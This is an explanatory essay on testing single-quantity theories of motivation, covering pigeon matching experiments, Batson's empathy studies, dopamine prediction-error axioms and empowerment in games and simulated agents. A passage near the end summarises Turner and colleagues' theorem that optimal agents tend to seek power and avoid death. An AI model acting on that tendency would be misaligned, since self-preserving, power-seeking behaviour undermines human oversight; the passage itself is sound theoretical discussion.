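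Herrnstein's result doesn't tell us whether pigeons maximise food, because a maximiser would do the same. If a bird pecks b times a minute at random moments, and a reward takes d minutes on average to become available, each peck earns

1/(db + 1)

rewards on average. One more peck per minute adds only about the square of this amount, because most of the food it collects would have gone to a later peck anyway. A maximiser shares out its pecks so that an extra one would add the same at either key. With two variable-interval keys, equal squares mean equal averages, so maximising and matching coincide.

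The two theories predict different behaviour if one key has a variable-ratio schedule, because an extra peck there earns as much as an average one. Suppose the ratio key gives a reward once in 100 pecks on average, the interval key takes a minute to load a reward, and the bird pecks 120 times a minute in total. A maximiser should peck the interval key 9 times a minute and the ratio key 111 times, and would earn about 121 rewards an hour. A matcher should peck the interval key 99 times a minute and the ratio key 21 times, and would earn 72 rewards an hour.

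Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave four pigeons this kind of choice in 1979. The birds approximately matched and, by the experimenters' calculation, earned about 60 fewer rewards an hour than they could have. In *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, Prelec (1983) compares the birds' bias with the theory's prediction. A maximiser should favour the ratio key, relative to strict matching, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pecks it requires, which is 10 for a key that gives a reward once in 100 pecks. The birds favoured it by a factor of about 2 when Herrnstein and Heyman counted pecks, and slightly favoured the interval key when they measured time.

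People can do just as badly. *Rational Choice Theory* (Herrnstein, 1990) describes an experiment in which 17 volunteers earned a few cents each time they pressed either of two keys, and had ten minutes to press as often as they could. The wait after pressing key 1 was two seconds shorter than after key 2, but the more often a volunteer had chosen key 1 over the last ten trials, the longer the wait after both keys. Always pressing key 2 would mean waiting four seconds each time, compared with six for always pressing key 1. All but one of the volunteers pressed key 1 most of the time.

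Herrnstein's explanation was that animals and people shift towards whichever alternative is currently more rewarding, and ignore how the shift will change the rewards. He called this melioration. The shifting stops when the alternatives are equally rewarding, which is the point the matching law predicts.

### Do pigeons value leisure?

In *Maximization Theory in Behavioral Psychology* (1981), Howard Rachlin, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Leonard Green argued that animals maximise the combined value of food and leisure, where leisure includes everything apart from the rewarded response, such as preening or looking around. A pigeon can rest while it waits for an interval key's next reward to become available, but on a ratio key it has to keep pecking to get one. A bird that gets less food by favouring the interval key may therefore be getting more leisure.

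This reply led to a new prediction, as Meehl would have required. If leisure explained the lost food, pigeons should come closer to maximising food once experimenters made the two alternatives equally restful. Without such a prediction, the reply could have fitted any result, because nobody can see how much a pigeon values leisure.

Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, tested this with two ratio schedules, which mostly removed the difference in leisure. Pecks at one key counted only towards that key's next reward, while pecks at the second counted towards both keys' next rewards. A maximiser should favour the second key, and the pigeons did.

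The direction of this bias was right, but its size may not have been. Prelec examined data that Rachlin had presented from what appears to be the same experiment. The ratio requirements were 15, 30, 60 and 90, so the square-root rule predicted biases of about 3.9, 5.5, 7.7 and 9.5 for a maximiser. According to Prelec, the data clearly did not show biases of that size. He added that the results could equally have been plotted as departures from maximising, which would have made them look like support for matching.

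Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on Concurrent Interval-Ratio Schedules*, removed the difference in effort more completely. Their pigeons had to peck only to switch between two schedules, not to get food. The clock for the first schedule ran all the time, and the clock for the second ran only while the bird had selected it. To maximise food, a bird should have spent most of its time on the second schedule and switched to the first occasionally. The pigeons matched instead, even under settings where matching earned the least food possible.

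Two of these birds happened to begin one stage of the experiment close to the best division of their time, with about 20 to 25 per cent on the schedule whose clock always ran. Over several weeks they moved away from it, and Herrnstein reports that they got over a third less food as a result. Their behaviour is hard to explain by saying they had never discovered the better strategy. The result also doesn't seem to be limited to laboratories. Herrnstein cites field studies of the pied wagtail, a small bird whose food supply near Oxford resembles these schedules, and which spends too much time where it needs to look only occasionally.

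Prelec argued that leisure couldn't have explained the original result anyway. A bird that moves one peck from the interval key to the ratio key still pecks and rests as much as before, so however much it values rest, it should make the move whenever this brings more food. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1983), in *Matching versus Maximizing*, replied that Prelec's reasoning was flawed and that their own data favoured maximising. Prelec describes them as saying that the more a bird pecks one key, the more burdensome each further peck on that key becomes.

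Suppose the penalty for each key is the square of the number of pecks there. For the same total of 120 pecks, 60 at each key give a penalty of 60² + 60² = 7,200, while 111 at one and 9 at the other give 111² + 9² = 12,402. The bird would have a reason not to concentrate on the ratio key. Prelec pointed out that, with a steep enough penalty, this assumption can fit any result between equal pecking and maximum food. He saw no reason why a pigeon should dislike favouring one key. Kagel and colleagues' reply seems ad hoc unless someone can find that dislike in another task.

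He also found a problem for maximisation when there is only one key. One pigeon had pecked 72 times a minute at an interval key that loaded a reward about every 5.4 minutes. At that rate each peck earned about 1/390 of a reward on average, but an extra peck added less than 1/150,000. A bird that maximises the value of food and rest should therefore work at least as hard at a ratio key that gives one reward per 150,000 pecks, or about 35 hours of continuous pecking. Prelec and his critics agreed that no pigeon would do this. A matcher should keep up the same rate on a ratio key that gives a reward about once in 400 pecks, which fits what pigeons do.

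### How both theories changed

By 1988, Rachlin and Green had evidence against strict versions of both matching and maximising. With Barbara Tormey, they designed a schedule on which matching predicts that a pigeon will spend all its time on the interval component, while maximising predicts a bias towards the ratio component. In *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988), they report that the birds spent about 25 per cent of their time on the ratio component but earned only about a third of the rewards that strict maximising predicts.

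They concluded that the theories were "compatible points of view". If pigeons care less about delayed rewards, they may still be maximising something, and if we divide up the alternatives differently, they may still be matching. The theories are compatible only because both had changed. The original versions made opposite predictions, and the pigeons' behaviour contradicted both.

Later work brought maximising back in other forms. Sakai and Fukai (2008) proved in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* that a learner will end up matching if it tries to maximise its average reward but ignores how its past choices affect present payoffs. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* treats matching as a compromise between getting rewards and avoiding difficult calculations. In simulations reported in *Matching provides efficient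 decisions* (2024), a matcher that had evaluated its options once got 86.7 per cent of the possible gain on average, while a maximiser needed 29 evaluations on average to do as well.

On these accounts, a pigeon that loses food by matching may be maximising food minus the effort of working out how to get more. Herrnstein and Heyman tested a different quantity. Researchers could test the new claim by measuring the effort of calculation separately or making the better strategy easier to find. Heyman and Herrnstein's two pigeons are hard to reconcile with this claim, because they began near the best strategy and abandoned it.

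The matching law has become more flexible too. Researchers now often use a generalised equation,

log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + log b

in which a measures the animal's sensitivity to differences in reward and b measures its bias towards one alternative. The original law is the special case in which both are 1. According to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026), the equation typically fits animals' choices closely, with a at about 0.8. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) reports that animals in most studies choose the better option less often than strict matching requires, and often lose rewards as a result. So the pigeons' behaviour refuted the claim that they maximise food, but it didn't show that the original matching law is exactly right.

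It didn't refute the claim that pigeons maximise utility either. Rachlin, Green, Kagel and Battalio had themselves written in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice* (1976) that the economists' theory is more a definition of utility than a psychological theory.

### Does anyone help for another person's sake?

The most familiar one-quantity theory of human motives is psychological egoism, the claim that people's ultimate goal is always their own benefit. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), published by the National Humanities Center, quotes the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who thought even "the most disinterested love" was a kind of bargain. An egoist can admit that people care for sick friends, but will say they do it for gratitude, a clear conscience or some other benefit to themselves.

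In his sermons of 1726, the English bishop Joseph Butler objected to the theory that people want only pleasure. He argued that eating pleases a hungry man because he wants food, and that if the man wanted only pleasure, nothing he got could please him. By the same argument, the pleasure of helping someone would show that the helper wanted that person to be better off.

Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson explain in *Unto Others* (1998) why this doesn't refute egoism. The desire for food may lead to eating and so to pleasure, but that doesn't explain why the man wants food. He may want it only because he expects to enjoy it. Butler showed that people want things other than pleasure, but not that they want them as ultimate goals.

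The psychologist Daniel Batson thought that experiments could do better. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), he and four colleagues tested the egoistic idea that we help people to stop feeling upset by their suffering. If so, we should help less when we can easily walk away. But walking away wouldn't achieve our goal if we wanted to relieve their suffering for its own sake.

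The participants were 44 female students. Each watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was visibly distressed and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of shocks. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

To vary empathy, Batson and colleagues showed each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either much like her own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some participants that they would have to watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, and others that they would have to watch them all. These are the percentages who offered to take the remaining shocks, with 11 students in each group:

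| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Participants in the low-empathy groups helped much less when they could easily leave, as the egoistic explanation predicts, but those in the high-empathy groups did not. If empathy had made no difference among those who could easily leave, the probability of the high-empathy group helping more by at least the observed margin would have been about one in a thousand.

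The groups were small, but a second experiment produced a similar contrast. Batson and colleagues gave participants a harmless pill and described its supposed side effects in a way that led them to interpret their reaction to Elaine as either empathy or personal distress. When escape was easy, 83 per cent of the empathy group helped, compared with 33 per cent of the distress group.

### One selfish motive after another

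Wanting to escape from distress is only one selfish motive. Batson and others spent years testing further ones, each with its own prediction.

When experimenters arranged that nobody would find out whether participants had helped, those who felt more empathy still offered more help. If empathic people helped more only because they feared that others would think badly of them for not helping, empathy should have made no difference in these experiments.

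If empathic people want the satisfaction of having helped, they should be disappointed when somebody else solves the problem first. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1988, some participants expected to help a person avoid shocks but then learned that the person was no longer in danger. Those who felt empathy were about as pleased as when they had provided the help themselves.

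Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for half an hour, so that helping couldn't improve it. These participants helped less, as Cialdini's explanation predicts. Batson and colleagues replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants expected something else to cheer them up soon. This should also have removed the selfish reason to help, but people who felt empathy helped just as much. The results conflict, though the placebo may also have reduced helping by distracting people from the person in need.

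Another possibility is that empathic people want to share the other person's joy. Batson and colleagues let participants choose between hearing more about someone in need and hearing about somebody else. They varied the chance that the news about the person in need would be good, from 20 to 80 per cent. People seeking joy should become keener to hear the news as it becomes more likely to be good, but those with high empathy did not.

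In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) concluded that empathy produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. They didn't deny that people often help for selfish reasons, but egoism is a claim about all motivation, so a single unselfish motive would refute it.

### Can an experiment exclude every selfish motive?

Sober and Wilson argued that experiments like Batson's can't exclude every egoistic explanation. Each experiment compares altruism with a particular selfish goal, but egoism is only the claim that there is always some selfish goal. In the experiment with Elaine, for example, participants who felt empathy might have expected memories of her to haunt them even if they left and no longer had to watch her.

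Experimenters later tested that explanation too, by varying how easily participants could put the victim out of their minds. Even when this was easy, people who felt more empathy still helped more than those who felt less. An egoist can respond by naming another benefit to the helper.

This resembles Watkins's problem with metals and acids, since egoism has the form "for every act there is some selfish benefit". As the disputes over utility showed, such a claim can still be refuted if all its versions share a consequence. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a possible shared consequence when he imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked. If people care only about how they feel, they should be willing to enter a machine that makes them believe Elaine is safe while leaving her to be shocked. Most people say they would refuse, but Sober and Wilson point out that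 a pleasure-seeker might refuse too, because deciding to enter would itself feel so unpleasant.

They therefore turned from behaviour to evolution. A parent who cares only about feeling good will help a child only if they believe helping will feel good. A parent who also cares directly about the child has a second reason to help, which can work when the first fails. If each reason leads to help 90 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently, at least one works 99 per cent of the time. Natural selection should then favour parents with both motives. The argument is weaker if the pleasure of helping is already a very reliable motive, or if the two motives tend to fail together.

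Batson's experiments show how far egoism can be tested. They make it unlikely that people with high empathy help Elaine merely to avoid watching her, and later studies make several other selfish motives less plausible. An egoist who now says they help for some unspecified inner benefit no longer predicts who will help when leaving is easy.

### Does the brain compute a reward?

Neuroscientists can look for the quantity itself. In 1993, Wolfram Schultz, Paul Apicella and Tomas Ljungberg studied nerve cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in thirsty monkeys. When a monkey had learned that a tone came before some fruit juice, the cells responded to the tone and not to the juice. This was awkward for the theory that dopamine signals pleasure. Researchers proposed instead that it signals a reward prediction error:

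prediction error = reward received − reward expected

An unexpected drop of juice produces a positive error, and an expected one produces none. Many learning algorithms use this kind of error to improve their estimates of how much reward to expect, and those estimates guide their choices.

To find prediction errors in the human brain, researchers usually write down a detailed model of what people find rewarding and how quickly they learn, then look for areas where activity correlates with the model's predictions. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) point out in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* that activity may correlate with these predictions even if the area represents something else. If the correlation is poor, researchers can blame the details of the model.

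The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean looked for consequences that all such models share. In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008), they gave the hypothesis an axiomatic basis, which their earlier paper *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007) outlines. Someone holds a lottery p and receives a prize z from it, and we measure the response δ(z, p). The hypothesis says that there is some reward function r such that the response increases with r(z), decreases with r(p), and is the same whenever a prize was fully expected. This implies three axioms:

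- **Prizes.** If one prize produces a larger response than another when they come from the same lottery, it also does so when they come from any other lottery that offers both.
- **Lotteries.** If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, any other prize that both lotteries offer does so too.
- **No surprise.** Every prize produces the same response if the person was certain to get it.

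No reward function fits responses that violate these axioms. Under two further technical conditions, some reward function fits whenever the responses satisfy the axioms. None of the axioms involves how much anyone likes juice or money.

Suppose a person can win or lose $5, and consider two made-up brain signals:

| | Signal 1, 25% chance of winning | Signal 1, 75% chance | Signal 2, 25% chance of winning | Signal 2, 75% chance |
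|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Lose $5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Signal 1 satisfies the first two axioms because winning always produces a larger response than losing, and either result produces a larger response when the chance of winning was low. If a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss both produce a response of 5, it satisfies the third axiom too.

Signal 2 is larger for whichever result was less likely. Its values imply that winning is more rewarding than losing when the chance of winning is 25 per cent, but less rewarding when the chance is 75 per cent. We can't fix this by assuming that the person is unusually fond of money or enjoys losing. Caplin and Dean write that a model that fails the axioms is "fundamentally wrong, not merely misspecified".

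Data that satisfy the axioms determine only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them, because any function that ranks prizes and lotteries in the same order as r fits equally well. Researchers had often assumed that a response twice as large meant a difference in reward twice as large, but Caplin and Dean showed that this inference requires stronger assumptions.

Rutledge and colleagues applied the axioms to measurements of human brain activity. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied them, but activity in the anterior insula did not, so no model of reward prediction error can account for it. Further analysis suggested that the insula may instead respond to how much a result stands out, somewhat like signal 2.

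This is an unusually clean refutation, because defenders can't rescue the claim about the insula by redefining reward. They could still question the measurements, since brain scans are noisy and show activity only indirectly. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the same axioms to the magnetic fields the brain produces during gambling, which give a better record of timing.

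The refutation is also narrow. The claim that some part of the brain signals prediction errors could still be true, because it needs only one region to pass the test. Even dopamine cells seem to respond in two stages, first to almost anything noticeable and then to its value as a reward. Some neuroscientists count the first stage as part of the prediction-error signal because it also depends on what the animal expected. They then need to say beforehand which responses would not fit the theory.

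Economists who defend the as-if version of utility theory can ignore the insula. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economic models make no predictions about brain activity, so brain scans can neither support nor refute them. Caplin and Dean linked brain activity to choice by adding the condition that people choose the lottery with the highest r. Suppose someone's striatum responds more strongly to cake than to fruit from the same lottery, but the person chooses fruit when offered either for certain. The signal could satisfy all three axioms, but the choice would still contradict the claim that the person maximises the reward it tracks. Caplin and Dean did not expect the link to be so simple, and thought it more usual to treat dopamine as one part of a larger process of learning and choice.

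## How has future-option maximisation fared against its rivals?

The pigeon experiments could refute food maximisation because matching predicted different behaviour. Such a contrast is harder to find for option maximisation, because agents that want other things also tend to keep their options open. A student who hopes to become a doctor and one who hopes to become an engineer may both take mathematics, even if neither values options for their own sake.

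### Goals that look like a love of options

Suppose an animal at the fork wants only one of five outcomes, the dish in the dead end or one of the four places behind the hall's exits, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants. It will turn right 80 per cent of the time, because four of the five outcomes lie that way. An option maximiser with a horizon of one move turns right every time. A right turn is therefore only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable for an option maximiser as for an animal that wants a single outcome.

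Repeating the trial with the same animal doesn't help. If it wants something behind the hall today and still wants it tomorrow, it will turn right both times, so ten right turns favour option maximisation by the same 1.25 to 1. Right turns by ten animals with unrelated tastes would favour it by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9 to 1. But an animal that will find out only later which outcome it wants also has a good reason to turn right every time, so no number of right turns could distinguish it from an option maximiser.

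*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result of this kind. If the five outcomes have different rewards and the dish has the highest, turning left is best. Swapping the dish's reward with that of a place behind the hall makes turning right best. Each arrangement that favours turning left can therefore be paired with one that favours turning right, and some that favour turning right are left over. Of the 120 ways to arrange five rewards, 24 favour turning left and 96 favour turning right.

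One definition of a state's power is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent doesn't discount the future. A dead end with one outcome then has a power of 1/2, while a hall leading to four outcomes has a power of 4/5, the average value of the highest of four such numbers.

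The same reasoning applies to staying alive. A Pac-Man player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward should avoid the ghost, even if the reward is unrelated to the game's usual score. Avoiding death was one of the more impressive results of the maximum occupancy simulations, but an agent with almost any goal would do it too. These theorems cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, and real agents are rarely optimal.

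Turner objects that the theory of causal entropic forces gets cause and effect backwards. In his view, intelligent behaviour often leads agents to keep their options open, but it doesn't follow that keeping options open produces intelligent behaviour. The objection also weakens the original case for empowerment. If animals and people have many different goals, we should expect the striving for status and money that impressed Klyubin and colleagues. Turner does think it plausible that people have evolved rules of thumb that push them to gain or keep power, other things being equal. This is close to the evolutionary version of the empowerment hypothesis.

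Some environments separate the two explanations better than the fork does. In an example adapted from the same paper, a traveller can settle in a clearing or in one of two valleys. The northern path leads to the clearing and then on to a junction where both valleys begin. The north-eastern path leads straight to the junction, with no way back to the clearing. An option maximiser goes north, because that path keeps three places open and the other keeps two. A traveller who just wants to reach the best place goes north only if that place is the clearing, which is true one time in three. Going north is therefore three times as likely under option maximisation, and going north-east counts against it.

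The evidence would be even stronger if we knew that the traveller wanted to reach a particular valley and took the longer route anyway, because they would then have given up time to keep an option they didn't need.

### An alchemy game

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two items at a time. Earth and fire make lava, for example. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of the game's 720 items produce anything. The game gives no external reward, but 563 players made more than 1,000 attempts.

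The researchers measured an item's empowerment by the number of different items it can help to make. For example, "human" helps to make 83 items, while "alien" helps to make just one, a UFO. This count is simpler than Klyubin and colleagues' full formula, but it ranks the items the same way if every recipe works reliably.

Players don't know the recipes, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what players might expect. They trained neural networks on the meanings of the items' names and part of the recipe list, then had them predict the remaining combinations. They paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and used a regression to see what distinguished the two. The coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty, which here means a preference for items the player had seldom used. Their method could not fully distinguish this preference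 from random choice.

Empowerment also helped predict when people stopped playing. Players were more likely to continue if they had recently made items with many uses (coefficient 0.41), and less likely to continue after recent successes as such (−0.31).

One simpler explanation for some of this is that players chose combinations that seemed likely to work. That could look like a preference for empowerment, since a combination that fails has none. To check, Brändle and colleagues compared each successful choice with a random successful one, and each failure with a random failure. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. We can't compare this directly with 0.38, because they calculated empowerment from the true recipes this time, but much of the original effect may have come from the wish to succeed. In a different analysis, which included the predicted chance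 of success, the coefficient was 0.12.

Players also tended to reuse items they had just used, partly because the game leaves unsuccessful items in the play area. This recency effect had a coefficient of 1.76, and after allowing for it, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40. More than four million attempts are enough to detect even a weak tendency with great confidence, so the results show that empowerment is related to people's choices but not that it explains most of them.

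Brändle and colleagues then built two smaller games with identical recipes. One kept the names and pictures, while the other scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense words such as "Fold" and "Nide". The 97 people who played the meaningful version made 466 attempts on average, compared with 159 for the 98 who played the scrambled version.

| | Meaningful items | Scrambled items |
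|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average number of items found | 89 | 28 |

Because the recipes were the same, their structure alone can't have produced the preference for empowering items. The players must have used their knowledge of the world, such as that humans make a lot of things. The result doesn't contradict option maximisation, since nobody can seek options they can't foresee. But a player trying to maximise options should gradually learn which nonsense items are productive. Brändle and colleagues didn't test this, because their model didn't include learning.

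Players may still have valued options only as a means to a larger collection. The researchers paid the players of the two smaller games for each new item. Suppose a player has ten attempts left and knows all the recipes. After making a human, the player could use the other nine attempts to make nine more items from it, while an alien would lead to only one. Anyone who wants a large collection should therefore make the human first. The online players received no money, but they may have wanted a large collection too, and nine of them found all 720 items. Brändle and colleagues mention two other possibilities, that players want to learn how the game works or that they set themselves goals such as making a solar cell or chicken soup.

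An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying players only for making one particular item that cannot be used to make others. If players gave up some of that money to make items with many uses, a wish to earn more could not explain their choice.

### Children, adults and software agents

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, extended a study that Du and others had presented in 2023. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older play Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Participants had up to 20 minutes and no instructions about what to achieve.

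The researchers used the recordings to calculate the entropy of the situations each player met, the information the player gained, and the player's empowerment. Players who scored higher on entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, but players who gained more information did not. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety, which entropy measures, may be a better guide early in exploration, and control, which empowerment measures, a better guide later.

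Their results don't show that the players were trying to maximise either quantity. The researchers calculated each player's empowerment from what that player had experienced, and added it up over all the situations in the game. They assumed that players had no control over the results of actions they had never tried, so anyone who got further in the game, for whatever reason, would tend to have a higher total.

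The software agents in the same study illustrate why we can't reliably tell whether an agent is pursuing a quantity from how much of it the agent ends up with. The researchers chose the agents' rewards, so we know what each was trained to pursue. An agent rewarded for achievements and health ended up with about as much entropy and empowerment as one rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, and with more empowerment than the children. Another agent was rewarded for entropy but ended up with less of it than the other two trained agents.

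Some of the children talked to themselves as they played, and those whose remarks more often expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). This hints at a different motive, but only ten children talked enough to be included, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested control and variety separately. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The first machine produced the same size of star whichever slot was used. The second produced a large, medium or small star, matching the slot. The third produced the three sizes at random. The second machine offers log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment, and the other two offer none.

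When choosing one machine to keep "to work to make new things", 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults picked the second. When choosing one to get more things to play with, 59 per cent of the adults picked it, but only 31 per cent of the children did, which is about what we would expect by chance. In both groups, more people chose the random machine for play than for work.

The choices for work are weak evidence for empowerment as a motive, since a controllable machine is useful to anyone with a job to do. The choices for play are more relevant, because Klyubin and colleagues expected empowerment to guide behaviour when no stronger drive was present. The adults' choices fit that idea, but the children's don't. A supporter of the maximum occupancy principle could say that children at play value unpredictability, which means β is positive. But the same children preferred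 the controllable machine for work, so β would have to depend on whether they were choosing for work or for play.

Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with infants that are harder to explain by an outside goal. In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In such experiments, babies continued even when they no longer watched the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. They smiled when their own actions produced the effect but not when it happened without them. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which made the mobile move less but let them compare the results.

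A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move would have no reason to keep still. The babies may have wanted control, or to find out what caused the movement. These motives are hard to separate because an agent that learns what its actions cause also gains control, as Yiu and colleagues argue.

### Paying to keep doors open

People sometimes give up money to keep an option, the kind of sacrifice a goal-seeker shouldn't make. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping doors open*, studied this with computer games in which players earned money by clicking inside rooms and used up a click whenever they changed rooms. In some games, the door to a room shrank while the player was elsewhere and eventually disappeared. Players kept rushing back to save doors, even when the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They earned about 15 per cent less as a result, and still went back to save doors when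 changing rooms also cost them cash.

These players were clearly not maximising their earnings. Another version of the game casts doubt on the apparent explanation that they were maximising their options instead. In that version, players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free. Letting a door vanish no longer closed off any rooms, so an option maximiser should have ignored it, but the players still hurried to save the doors. Shin and Ariely took this as initial evidence that people do so because they dislike losing things, rather than because they want flexibility.

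### Paying to close them

Other people deliberately limit their options. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported an experiment with professionals on a course at MIT, who had three papers to write during the term. The students set their own binding deadlines and would lose 1 per cent of the grade for each day a paper was late. Most set deadlines before the last day of the course, although choosing that day for all three papers would have kept the most options open, since they could still have handed them in early.

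In 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described a stricter commitment that they had offered to smokers in the Philippines. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. About 11 per cent of the smokers offered the commitment accepted it. Those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

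A defender of option maximisation can reply that commitment protects later options, because people who stop smoking tend to live longer. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at every step, including smoking, and will die after 20 steps if it smokes. Without smoking, it has nine actions at every step and never dies. Under the maximum occupancy principle, with α at 1, β at 0 and γ at 0.9, the two lives are worth

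smoking: ln 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 20.2

not smoking: ln 9/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 22.0

so the agent does better without smoking. With γ at 0.8, the values are about 11.4 and 11.0, and it does better to smoke. The reply therefore needs a fairly long horizon.

But the calculation explains only why an agent might stop smoking, not why it would risk money to make smoking costly. An agent that could smoke but hardly ever does would live almost as long and have one more option. Under the occupancy principle, the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum with one positive term for each available action, so an extra action always raises it if the other terms stay the same. An extra action can't lower empowerment either, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing among the actions, including ways that never use the extra one. An agent that expects to go on maximising its options therefore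 has no reason to pay to lose one.

Exceptions arise when a commitment changes what other people do. A borrower who pledges a house as security gives up some freedom to sell it but gets a loan. The smokers got no such benefit, because those who passed the test received only their own money back. They had a reason to sign up only if they expected to make later choices that they wanted to prevent.

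A defender could accept this and say that people maximise options over a long horizon when they plan, and over a short one when a cigarette is in front of them. But someone must then specify beforehand how the horizon shrinks. This version still has trouble with commitments that protect none of a person's own later options, such as an irrevocable gift to charity. Binding commitments may be unusual, since most smokers turned the contract down, but a hypothesis about all behaviour has to cover the people who make them.

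### Three theories in one small world

Option theories also compete with one another. Turner and colleagues describe two environments that we can turn into mazes. In each, an animal chooses between two rooms and then ends up in one of two others. The first choice determines the final room in the first maze, but the animal can choose again in the second. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start of both mazes, whether the horizon is one move or two, because it depends only on what the animal senses at the end. The occupancy principle counts variety along the way, so it predicts a preference for the second maze.

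*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares simulated agents in a richer setting, a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent loses one unit of energy at each step and dies when it runs out. Eating restores 15 units, but an agent can hold no more than 30. Food disappears and reappears at random, and an agent has to visit a source to find out whether it has any.

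The maximum occupancy agent moved back and forth between the two food sources, wandering widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and heading for food when it had less. The active inference agent's behaviour depended on how reliably it was set to choose its best action. At a low setting it roamed and survived for an average of 539 steps, while at a high setting it spent 99.8 per cent of its time at a single source and survived for 4,883.

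The fairest comparison uses an active inference agent whose actions were about as varied as the occupancy agent's and whose lifespan was similar:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent travelled less often than the occupancy agent at every setting the modellers tried. Both agents became less adventurous when hungry, so that change doesn't distinguish them.

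The empowerment agent found one source and stayed near it, but this may be weak evidence about empowerment. The agent looked only five steps ahead, and the second source was eight steps from the first. The other two agents had effective horizons of about 100 steps. With five possible actions, the computer must consider 3,125 action sequences per state for a horizon of five steps. A horizon of ten would require nearly ten million, which the modellers judged to be too much computation.

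The active inference results also depend on how heavily the modellers penalised death. With no penalty, some agents behaved randomly and self-destructively. The penalty that matched the agents' other preferences was about 1,382, and with it they lived long but explored little. The modellers used 100, which let the agents both survive and explore. They say the occupancy principle needed no tuning, though they did choose a β of 0 and a γ of 0.99.

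The modellers fitted no animal data, so the simulations show that the theories can be told apart, but not which one is right about animals. An experimenter could build a similar arena for rats and count their trips between two feeders. A rat that wanted only food would have little reason to cross the arena if the feeder beside it kept refilling. Frequent trips by well-fed rats would count against food maximisation and against active inference as simulated here. They would not establish the occupancy principle, because the rats might be curious about the other feeder.

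### Flies that mostly sit still

Any test on animals also needs a null model, in which they maximise nothing. Takahashi and El Hady (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior*, propose one. An animal continues with one behaviour until it meets a constraint, such as a wall or the end of its energy, and then starts another at random. Over a long recording, the share of time that each behaviour takes up is

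share of time = (share of starts × average duration) / average duration of all bouts

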